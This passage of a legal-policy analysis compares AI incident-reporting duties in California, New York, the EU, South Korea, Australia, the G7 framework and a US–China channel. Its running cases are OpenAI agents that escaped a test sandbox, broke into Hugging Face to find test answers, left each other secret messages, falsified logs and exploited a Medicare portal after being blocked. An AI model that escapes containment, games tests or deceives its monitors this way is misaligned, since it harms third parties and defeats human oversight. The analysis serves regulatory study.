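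Only the rule about deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. A developer does not have to tell the state that a leading model's weights were stolen unless the theft causes death or injury, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) confirms. The definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, reproduced by FindLaw, also covers theft that damages property, but it doesn't extend the developer's duty to report.

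A law-firm article on Mondaq lists what counts as a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI can cause the harm directly or indirectly. A single serious illness is enough, so the definition covers events much smaller than a catastrophe, but it does not mention break-ins as such.

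### Deadlines and recipients

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
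| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| EU, high-risk AI systems | National authorities | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 at the earliest |

Illinois's duty starts on the same day as New York's, so neither state could have required a report about the breaches of 2026.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but the two periods may start at different points. Under the version of New York's law signed in December 2025, the 72 hours run from when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). A company that took ten days to make that determination would have 13 days in all, almost as long as in California.

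The American reports can be very short. California's reporting section, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four items for New York. Members of the public can report too, so Hugging Face could have used California's portal itself. However, the state must review developers' reports, while reviewing reports from the public is optional.

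In the EU, the rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems use the same definition of a serious incident but apply to different companies. A high-risk system is a product for a sensitive use, such as medicine or hiring. If a doctor harms a patient by relying on a medical program's wrong analysis, the program's provider would have to report it to a national authority. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. OpenAI's agents fell under the rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

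"Without undue delay" is vague, and the Code of Practice gives it numbers. A company that signs the safety chapter, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, promises a first report within a fixed period after learning that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

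It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day category matters most here because it covers a break-in even without proof that anyone was hurt. A company that has not signed could argue that a break-in with limited damage was not a serious incident.

### Two disclosure histories

OpenAI's agents were also active on DseWiki, a German collaborative site for developers. The public record contains much less information about who learned what, and when, in that case.

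| Step | Hugging Face | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 9 to 13 July | 11 May to 2 July |
| Discovery | Hugging Face found the intrusion by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Date unclear |
| Notice to the victim | Hugging Face found out for itself; the two companies were working together by 21 July | No date given |
| Notice to the European Commission | Before OpenAI went public on 21 July | OpenAI filed a report; the Commission would not say when |
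| Notice to police and other authorities | OpenAI says it contacted them, without dates | No date given |
| Notice to California | No report confirmed | No report confirmed |
| Publication | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Press reports on 4 September |

The California State Assembly's hearing paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the dates of the July intrusion. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents got out and went to Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

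Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests only days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident gives the date as 20 July. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, it would have had to rely on OpenAI for a warning. Neither California's reporting section nor the AI Act's duty to report to the Commission requires a developer to warn the victim.

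On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI traced the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it probably told the Commission within about a day, well within the Code's five-day limit. The Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August. OpenAI may have wanted to stay on good terms with its future supervisor or to avoid surprising it, so its prompt notice is only weak evidence that the legal duty works.

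The DseWiki activity lasted more than seven weeks. According to ABC Color's summary of their findings, four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents stored results on the site and left links and answers for later agents. Some also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

The public learned of OpenAI's part nine weeks after the activity stopped, when Reuters reported it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when it arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported on time. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but that does not establish when OpenAI learned about this site. A report filed in September would have been months late if OpenAI knew about the site in May, but it could have been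 prompt if OpenAI first heard of the site from the researchers.

The Commission can ask OpenAI for that date as part of its wider requests for information. A fine would be harder to justify, because the activity ended a month before the Commission gained the power to impose one.

OpenAI has since said it will develop standards for when and how to report misbehaviour it finds during training, testing and use, according to Infobae. Such standards could help other developers, but OpenAI could also change them, since it would be writing its own rules.

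### What California received

On 10 August, two California Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's SB 53 portal had received any reports. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, did not answer yes or no but said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

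Snow did not say which threshold he meant. SB 53 has one for the computation used to train a model and others for the harm an incident causes. Mission Local understood him to mean that the incident did not qualify, and an office spokesperson later told the outlet that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local adds that the law did not cover the DseWiki case either.

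Nothing public shows that the office received an SB 53 report about either event, though one may exist. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal as confidential, and the law exempts incident reports from the state's public records act, so a journalist can't use that act to obtain one. The exemption lets the office withhold a report but doesn't forbid officials from saying whether any have arrived, so Snow could probably have told Bauer-Kahan how many the office had received.

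The first official figures may come in 2027, when the office must begin publishing a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. But the office will combine and anonymise the information, and leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach qualified

Arnold and Llerena examined this question in July. The breach had injured nobody and caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the rule about deception could still apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass a test with stolen answers, but the facts then public did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They found it hardest to show that the event demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

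The evidence of deception has become stronger since Snow gave the state's view. More than two weeks later, in late August, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. On almost any reading, a model that falsifies its logs is deceiving the people who monitor it.

KQED reads the law as excluding the breach for another reason, because it happened during a safety evaluation. But the exclusion covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better. It would also preserve the exclusion's purpose, which is to spare companies from reporting every deception they deliberately provoke in a laboratory.

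It is still unclear whether the breaches posed a catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and did little lasting damage. A regulator could say that hundreds of agents escaped, worked together and attacked a third party, and that this was an early form of the loss of control SB 53 describes. Both positions seem reasonable, so catastrophic risk is a poor basis for a reporting rule. A state wants early reports so that it can find out how dangerous an event was, but SB 53 requires the developer to judge the danger before it knows whether it has to report.

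Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and of other events that reveal unexpected abilities or failed safeguards. They would also let regulators adjust the list and demand more detail. California does not require a company's report to cover how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to notice the escape, or whether it had seen warning signs.

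The main drawback of a broader duty is that a small state office might receive many reports about minor events. Security teams would also have to write these reports while still containing an attack. But neither burden looks large when a report needs only four items, and a state could accept a one-line notice first and the details later.

In August, OpenAI called for California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could defeat another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would help a company notice an escape sooner, but the state would still need to require the company to report what it found.

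California's legislature chose a definition of a reportable incident that leaves out most incidents without injuries. It could change that definition without another government's approval. The problem has little to do with leverage, since Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation that could obtain far more than an incident report would contain.

### Tests before a model goes on sale

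The European Commission faces a different gap, because the AI Act exempts testing of models not yet on the market unless it takes place in real-world conditions. Specialists therefore doubt that the Act covers the July breaches, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays a Euronews report. But a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

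The Act's wording supports the sceptics. Even a test that goes badly wrong takes place before the company puts the model on the market. The exception for real-world tests doesn't obviously help the Commission. The Act defines such a test as trying a system out for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI had planned a closed test, and its agents left it without permission.

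The Commission can argue that the exemption exists because a closed test affects nobody outside the company, and that this reason no longer applies once the agents break into someone else's computers. On the sceptics' reading, a developer whose unreleased model did serious damage in Europe would not have to report it to the Commission, while a developer whose released product did less damage would. Lawmakers probably did not want this result, but a court may still read the law that way.

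The agents ran on two models, and the argument for requiring a report seems stronger if it covers only GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. A company's duties for a model it sells in the EU don't lapse when it tests that model again. If GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe by July, the Commission could demand a report about that model's part in the attack without settling the status of the unreleased one. Separating the two models' roles might be difficult, since they operated together.

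The EU's Court of Justice may not get to settle this dispute soon, because OpenAI and Anthropic have informed the Commission anyway. It would matter more if a developer refused to report.

California's law clearly covers unreleased models, since its reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use, but it covers few of the events. The EU's rules cover more of them but may not apply to unreleased models. A developer whose unreleased model broke into a company without injuring anyone might therefore not have to report it to either California or the EU.

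### One incident against every deadline

The following invented case avoids both gaps. A developer in San Francisco sells a frontier model in New York, Illinois and the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice. In February 2027 it loses control of one of its agents, which breaks into a company that makes hospital software and alters some of the software's files. As a result, a patient in Albany and another in Lyon receive the wrong dose of a drug and suffer serious injuries.

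At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the developer discovers what its agent has done. Other hospitals are still using the altered files, so more patients are in danger. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, its lawyers conclude that this is a critical safety incident. In the timetable below, New York's 72 hours run from that conclusion.

| Latest time | Rule | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | California, 24 hours for imminent danger | Police, or another suitable authority |
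| Saturday 6 March | Code of Practice, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The Commission's AI Office |
| Saturday 6 March, 9 a.m. | New York, 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Tuesday 16 March | California, 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| 19 May, if the developer resolves the incident on 20 March | Code of Practice, final report after 60 days | The Commission's AI Office |

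The developer must also report to Illinois, because loss of control has caused an injury. The Code would allow 15 days to report the harm to the patients' health, but the shorter deadline for the break-in makes that irrelevant. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will not yet apply.

The developer must meet all of these duties, but they don't conflict. Each deadline is a latest time, so the developer can meet all the early ones by writing down the basic facts on Monday night and sending them to everyone. California and New York require the same four items, and the Commission also expects the developer to say how it will address the problem. None of these rules forbids telling another authority, although a national-security law might.

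The burden is mostly paperwork, with five recipients and at least one follow-up. If Congress or a federal agency created a reporting rule at least as strict as California's, the state's Office of Emergency Services could shorten the list by letting developers follow the federal rule instead. SB 53 has no similar option for reports made to New York or the EU.

By 16 March, several American authorities and the AI Office know what happened. A hospital in São Paulo that uses the same software may know nothing, and neither may Brazil's government. SB 53's information-sharing clause names state and federal bodies but no foreign governments. Article 78(5) of the AI Act does allow the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries that have agreed to protect it, but the agreement has to be in place and the Commission has to decide to send the report. The G7 and the US–China channels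 are attempts to fill this gap.

A company can also choose to tell other governments itself. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the company had begun sharing what it had learned about safe testing with the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models. Britain could receive this information without California's permission, but it relied on OpenAI's willingness to share it.

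If the developer in the example had posted an account on its website on 2 March, the hospital in São Paulo and other developers could have read it that day. Informing other developers can matter as much as telling a regulator. After OpenAI published its account in July, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the search. A confidential report to officials in Sacramento would not have prompted it unless they had passed on a warning.

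There are good reasons to keep the first report secret. A public account might show attackers a flaw before anyone has fixed it, and a company may write more frankly to a regulator if people who might sue it cannot read the report. Those reasons weaken once the company has fixed the flaw. Arnold and Llerena would let governments share what they learn with the public and with companies at risk. California's yearly summary cannot replace such a warning, because it might not cover a March 2027 incident until 2028 and would not name the software.

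## Smaller markets: South Korea's AI law and Australia's Medicare breach

OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face break-in before it told the public. It took much longer to tell Australia about a break-in there. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. The government heard nothing until 10 September, when OpenAI wrote to an inbox that officials checked once a day.

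Most countries could end up in Australia's position, because few are home to a leading developer and few have so many customers that a developer would not risk losing them. Australia also had no AI law. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that in December 2025 the government dropped a plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing law. South Korea is also a smaller market than the EU or the United States, but its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

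### A representative in South Korea

The Korean Act covers AI activities anywhere in the world that affect South Korea's market or users (Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*). The EU similarly claims authority over foreign AI systems whose output people use in Europe.

Article 36 gives the government someone to contact. A foreign AI company with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three thresholds. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US Commerce Department, lists them:

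- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year.

A smaller company may also need a representative if the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, has fined it for ignoring an order.

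*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, criticizes these thresholds for sparing all but the largest technology companies. That seems too harsh, because a company has to meet only one threshold, and $6.6 million in AI revenue is not much. OpenAI has already named a representative under Korea's privacy law and says it will also follow the AI Basic Act's rule, according to Digital Today.

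The law firm Shin & Kim explains that the representative must submit the results of a company's safety measures for large AI systems. The representative also asks the ministry to confirm whether a product counts as "high-impact", a category that covers uses such as health care, hiring and lending.

South Korea's safety duties for large systems apply to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California, New York and Illinois. They apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that the operator may have to report the results to the ministry, which would add a duty of transparency towards the regulator to the duty to manage risk.

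Companies that offer generative or high-impact AI must also tell users in advance that they are using AI. A chatbot can do this with a logo or an on-screen notice. Under Korean guidance, realistic images, video or audio that people can download and share should carry clearer labels. A company can easily add a notice to its Korean app without changing anything elsewhere, but a label inside a video stays in the file wherever it is shared.

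### A fine of about $20,000

The penalties are very small. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) explains that when a company breaks the rules on high-impact AI, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem and can fine it, by up to 30 million won, only if it ignores the order. That maximum is about $20,000, or a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, it is 0.003% of that revenue.

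The ministry is deferring investigations and these fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. There has therefore been little chance to see what happens under the Act when a company refuses to comply.

The safety report in the first section's invented example cost €3 million to write, far more than the Korean fine, so a company minimising its costs would not have produced it for Korea alone. But a developer that has already assessed the same model for California may only have to translate and file its summary. It also has reasons to stay on good terms with the ministry, which can order a company to correct or suspend a service. If the ministry could enforce a suspension, losing Korean customers would cost a large developer far more than $20,000.

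IAPP calls South Korea's AI law "largely an empty shell". That fits its penalties, but Korea can still expect companies to submit filings that reuse work done for California. It would find it much harder to get a document that no larger jurisdiction requires.

### American pressure on Korean rules

The best-documented American objections to Korean digital regulation concern platforms. In 2025 Korean lawmakers were considering a Platform Competition Promotion Act, modelled partly on the EU's Digital Markets Act. The bill would stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products. On 24 July six members of the US House Judiciary Committee wrote to Korea's competition authority to complain that it singled out American companies and spared their Korean and regional rivals. They asked for a briefing within two weeks.

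The letter came shortly after trade talks between the two countries. Lee (2025), in *Digital Regulation Is No Longer Just Domestic Policy*, argues that Washington increasingly treats other countries' platform rules as trade barriers. That month the United States had imposed tariffs and sanctions on Brazil after its courts took action over platforms. Six legislators can't impose a tariff, but a country that exports heavily to the United States has good reason to take such a letter seriously.

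The objections to South Korea's AI Basic Act were milder, and were ordinary lobbying over the details of a law that had already passed. CCIA (2025), the American industry group that also wants one national AI law in the United States, commented in October 2025 on the draft decree implementing the Act. It had serious concerns about the transparency duties, the impact assessments and how the decree would identify high-impact AI, and it wanted more precise definitions.

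In its guide, the US Commerce Department doesn't object to the Act. It tells American companies to prepare notices in Korean, check whether they need a representative, and treat compliance as part of entering the market. The department's export advisers have a different job from its trade negotiators, so the guide doesn't show that the US government has no objections. Still, the contrast with the US response to the platform bill fits what each law would mean for American companies. The platform bill threatened how companies such as Google and Apple make money, while the AI Act mostly requires notices, risk management and filings.

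Korea may have chosen small fines because they benefit its own developers as well as foreign ones. The Act is partly a programme to build up Korea's AI industry, and the ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation". Trade pressure might also have led to the small fines, but that explanation is less simple.

### Eighty-three days

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

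When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach on 23 November. All but the last two dates below come from the timeline that Information Age compiled from these messages in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

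| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
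| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI apparently did not know about its agent's breach for roughly the first 54 days. It found the breach while searching billions of old test and training runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

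OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but did not mention the breach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told the hearing that Altman had not known about the breach, although others in the company had.

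The government was responsible for the last delay. OpenAI had sent its email to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. On 18 September a briefing for the responsible minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. The AI Safety Institute heard of the breach only after one of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told the institute.

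Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and had used an unacceptable channel. Kwon largely agreed, saying in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that the company should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. He also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

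### Whether Australian law set a deadline

No Australian law appears to have given OpenAI a deadline. At the October hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to work out its own standard, and that a law could provide one.

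TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) refers to new Australian rules that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but it treats a duty on AI companies whose own products break into something as a possible future reform. The existing rules seem to be written for the organisation that suffers the intrusion. The duty to report data breaches under Australian privacy law similarly falls on whoever holds the personal data, and the Medicare portal held only aggregate statistics.

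Breaking into a computer is a crime in Australia, and the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence. But a law that punishes intrusion doesn't normally require the intruder to report what happened.

A 72-hour reporting rule for AI companies would have shortened only the second delay. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI recorded the breach, which was no later than 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 15 August. Australia would have learned of the flaw 26 days earlier and could have taken the portal offline sooner, but it would still have known nothing for the first eight weeks.

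Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). By then OpenAI was under heavy public criticism in Australia, so its speed is not a reliable guide to how a company would behave without such scrutiny.

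### What Australia plans to require

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach and announced legislation. It plans to introduce the bill in 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

The rules would apply to frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to publish a safety and security framework and notify the government of incidents "rapidly", which are transparency duties of the kinds California already imposes. They would also have to let outsiders evaluate their models, maintain security controls, manage serious risks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator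 would enforce these duties with "significant penalties".

The announcement does not define a frontier company or an incident, set penalties, or specify how many hours "rapidly" allows. The rapid review recommends that reporting cover misaligned behaviour (an AI system doing what its users did not intend) as well as cyber incidents involving agents. If Parliament adopts that wording, the duty could cover the Medicare breach, which injured nobody and would not have met California's definition.

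The review also suggested making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). A parliamentary committee has since published 46 recommendations, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wants clear deadlines for incident reports, and evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access". For companies that train their models abroad, it suggests relying on the international network of AI safety institutes, because Australia could hardly place its own staff in a San Francisco office without the company's consent.

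The committee would also stop regulators from using the information in a compulsory report to penalise the company that filed it, though regulators could still investigate independently. Kwon's testimony showed that a company can often keep a breach secret, and this protection addresses that problem.

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting a breach would cost a company A$2 million, mostly in penalties based on its own report, and that an unreported breach has a 1 in 20 chance of being discovered. The fine for failing to report would have to exceed A$40 million for silence to cost more on average. If the protection cut the cost of reporting to A$200,000, a fine above A$4 million would be enough. A small market that can't credibly threaten enormous fines therefore has a particular reason to make reporting cheap.

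Australia also has some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, even though neither is based there. Both have agreed to be the main buyers of computing power from large data centres planned in the country, and both projects are awaiting clearance. TimesLIVE reports that the breach may lead planning authorities to give more weight to whether a company benefits the community.

The United States could retaliate. The Trump administration has already objected to Australia's social media ban for children under 16, its news levies on platforms and its plan to let users opt out of algorithms. As in Korea, those disputes concern platforms. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told Parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, which makes it harder for Washington to present such a law as an attack on American business.

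### What larger markets can and cannot provide

Smaller countries already benefit from disclosure laws elsewhere. Officials in Seoul or Canberra can read the frameworks and system cards that California makes companies publish, and use them to ask better questions. Because Korea uses the same computing threshold, companies should be able to reuse their risk assessments there more easily.

Australia also benefited from publicity about Hugging Face, because the review that followed uncovered the Medicare breach. But no law is known to have required that review, and OpenAI chose what to search for and whom to tell. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

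Services Australia could not have learned of the flaw in its portal from public frameworks. It might have learned of it from an incident report, but California and the EU do not require developers to send these reports to victims. A smaller country that wants to be sure of direct notice needs to impose its own reporting duty.

Korea's Act might not have done much better. If the agent had broken into a Korean health portal instead, the ministry could have called OpenAI's representative once it knew about the breach. But the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists no article of the Act devoted to incident reports, so the breach might have gone unreported until a later filing about safety measures. Because nobody died and the agent took no personal records, the ministry would probably have deferred any investigation during the grace period.

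A duty to give notice of local harm should be among the easier ones for a small market to impose. The country has a strong claim to apply its law to the company because the intrusion affects computers within its borders. Sending an email costs the company almost nothing. Unlike the order that X hide a video worldwide, the duty doesn't affect people in other countries.

Its weakness is that it works best against companies that already have something at stake in the country. Australia's planned rules cover companies that wish to operate there, but an agent can break into an Australian website even if its developer has never had an Australian customer. Parliament could extend the duty to anyone whose agent causes harm in Australia, much as Korea's Act covers foreign activity that affects its market or users. Australia would then have a valid claim against a company with no Australian business,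 but little means of enforcing it.

Better monitoring of the government's own systems would help regardless of which company was responsible for a breach. The portal's defences blocked the agent at first, but nobody at Services Australia noticed when it got in. Albanese said the government would also investigate why its systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

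## Disclosure by agreement: the G7 reporting framework and the US–China incident channel

Australia can require a developer with Australian customers to report a break-in, but it has little power over one without any. Governments have begun to fill gaps like this by agreement. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has a common questionnaire in which organisations describe how they manage AI risks. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. Neither arrangement puts a binding duty on any company.

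### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 wrote a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. It later asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor who follows the code. The OECD launched a reporting framework for this purpose in February 2025.

Participating organisations answer questions about the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists risk identification, information security, governance and safety research among the subjects of the first version. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* adds incident reporting and information sharing. But the questions are about policies and practices, so a company can describe its procedure for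 reporting incidents without disclosing any incidents.

The first round produced 25 reports. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version aimed partly at small firms, with separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use them. By 30 November 2026, 35 organisations had filed reports that year, according to the OECD's list. Ten were French, eight Japanese and seven American. None was British or Italian, although both countries belong to the G7.

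The larger total is a poor measure of participation by frontier AI developers because it includes organizations such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere all filed. The list includes no Chinese developer and does not name Meta or xAI, though one American entry is unnamed.

In May, more than 50 organisations pledged to complete the new questionnaire (OECD, 2026). Six months later, only about 20 of them had done so. Mistral AI and Amazon were among those that had not, although Amazon had filed in 2025. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time, but nobody can penalise them if they don't.

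The OECD does not verify submissions before it publishes them, and it tells organisations to leave out anything confidential. A Hiroshima report is therefore weaker evidence than the framework the same company publishes in California, where the state can fine a large developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

Companies that complete the questionnaire answer similar questions, so a reader can compare Cohere's answers with OpenAI's, whether or not Canadian law requires Cohere to publish anything. This helps only with companies willing to take part, and a developer with something to hide can decline.

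### A common form for incident reports

The OECD published a separate template for AI incident reports in February 2025. Its 29 criteria include what happened, who was harmed and what kind of system was involved. The template doesn't require anyone to report, but governments can build it into their own laws so that reports in different countries use the same terms.

It builds on definitions the OECD settled the year before. An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The Medicare breach hurt nobody but would probably count at least as a hazard, as would the theft of a leading model's weights before anyone misused them.

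If California decided to cover events that injure nobody, it could borrow the OECD's wording for hazards. Shared terms make such a reform easier to write, but each legislature still has to decide how much disclosure to require.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The US–China channel began as an American proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held under their existing trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

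Both governments announced the channel after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called it an AI dialogue, placed the next exchange "in November 2026" and referred to "AI incidents". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports, but the Chinese text didn't use it.

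Neither text defined an incident, set a deadline or specified who would answer the call. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person on the Chinese negotiating side who expected the November talks to take up specific issues (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The account thought these should include which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would follow if one side failed to report. Bessent's public description on 10 November was less specific. He spoke of a direct channel for serious incidents and of exchanging best practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

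Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports no comment from him on the incident channel.

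The leaders therefore discussed AI in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed the separate round of talks between officials for 27 November, but it remains unconfirmed whether those talks took place. Neither government had published rules for the channel by early December.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission.

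The United States has no such federal reporting duty, and the state laws have gaps. Suppose an AI agent from a San Francisco developer broke into a Shanghai hospital's booking system and harmed nobody. California probably would not require the developer to report it, so officials in Washington might have nothing to pass on. If the hospital found the intrusion first, Chinese officials would be asking about an attack the American government did not know about. The international arrangement here depends on a domestic reporting duty that the United States could create without waiting for China.

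### Whether cooperation is essential

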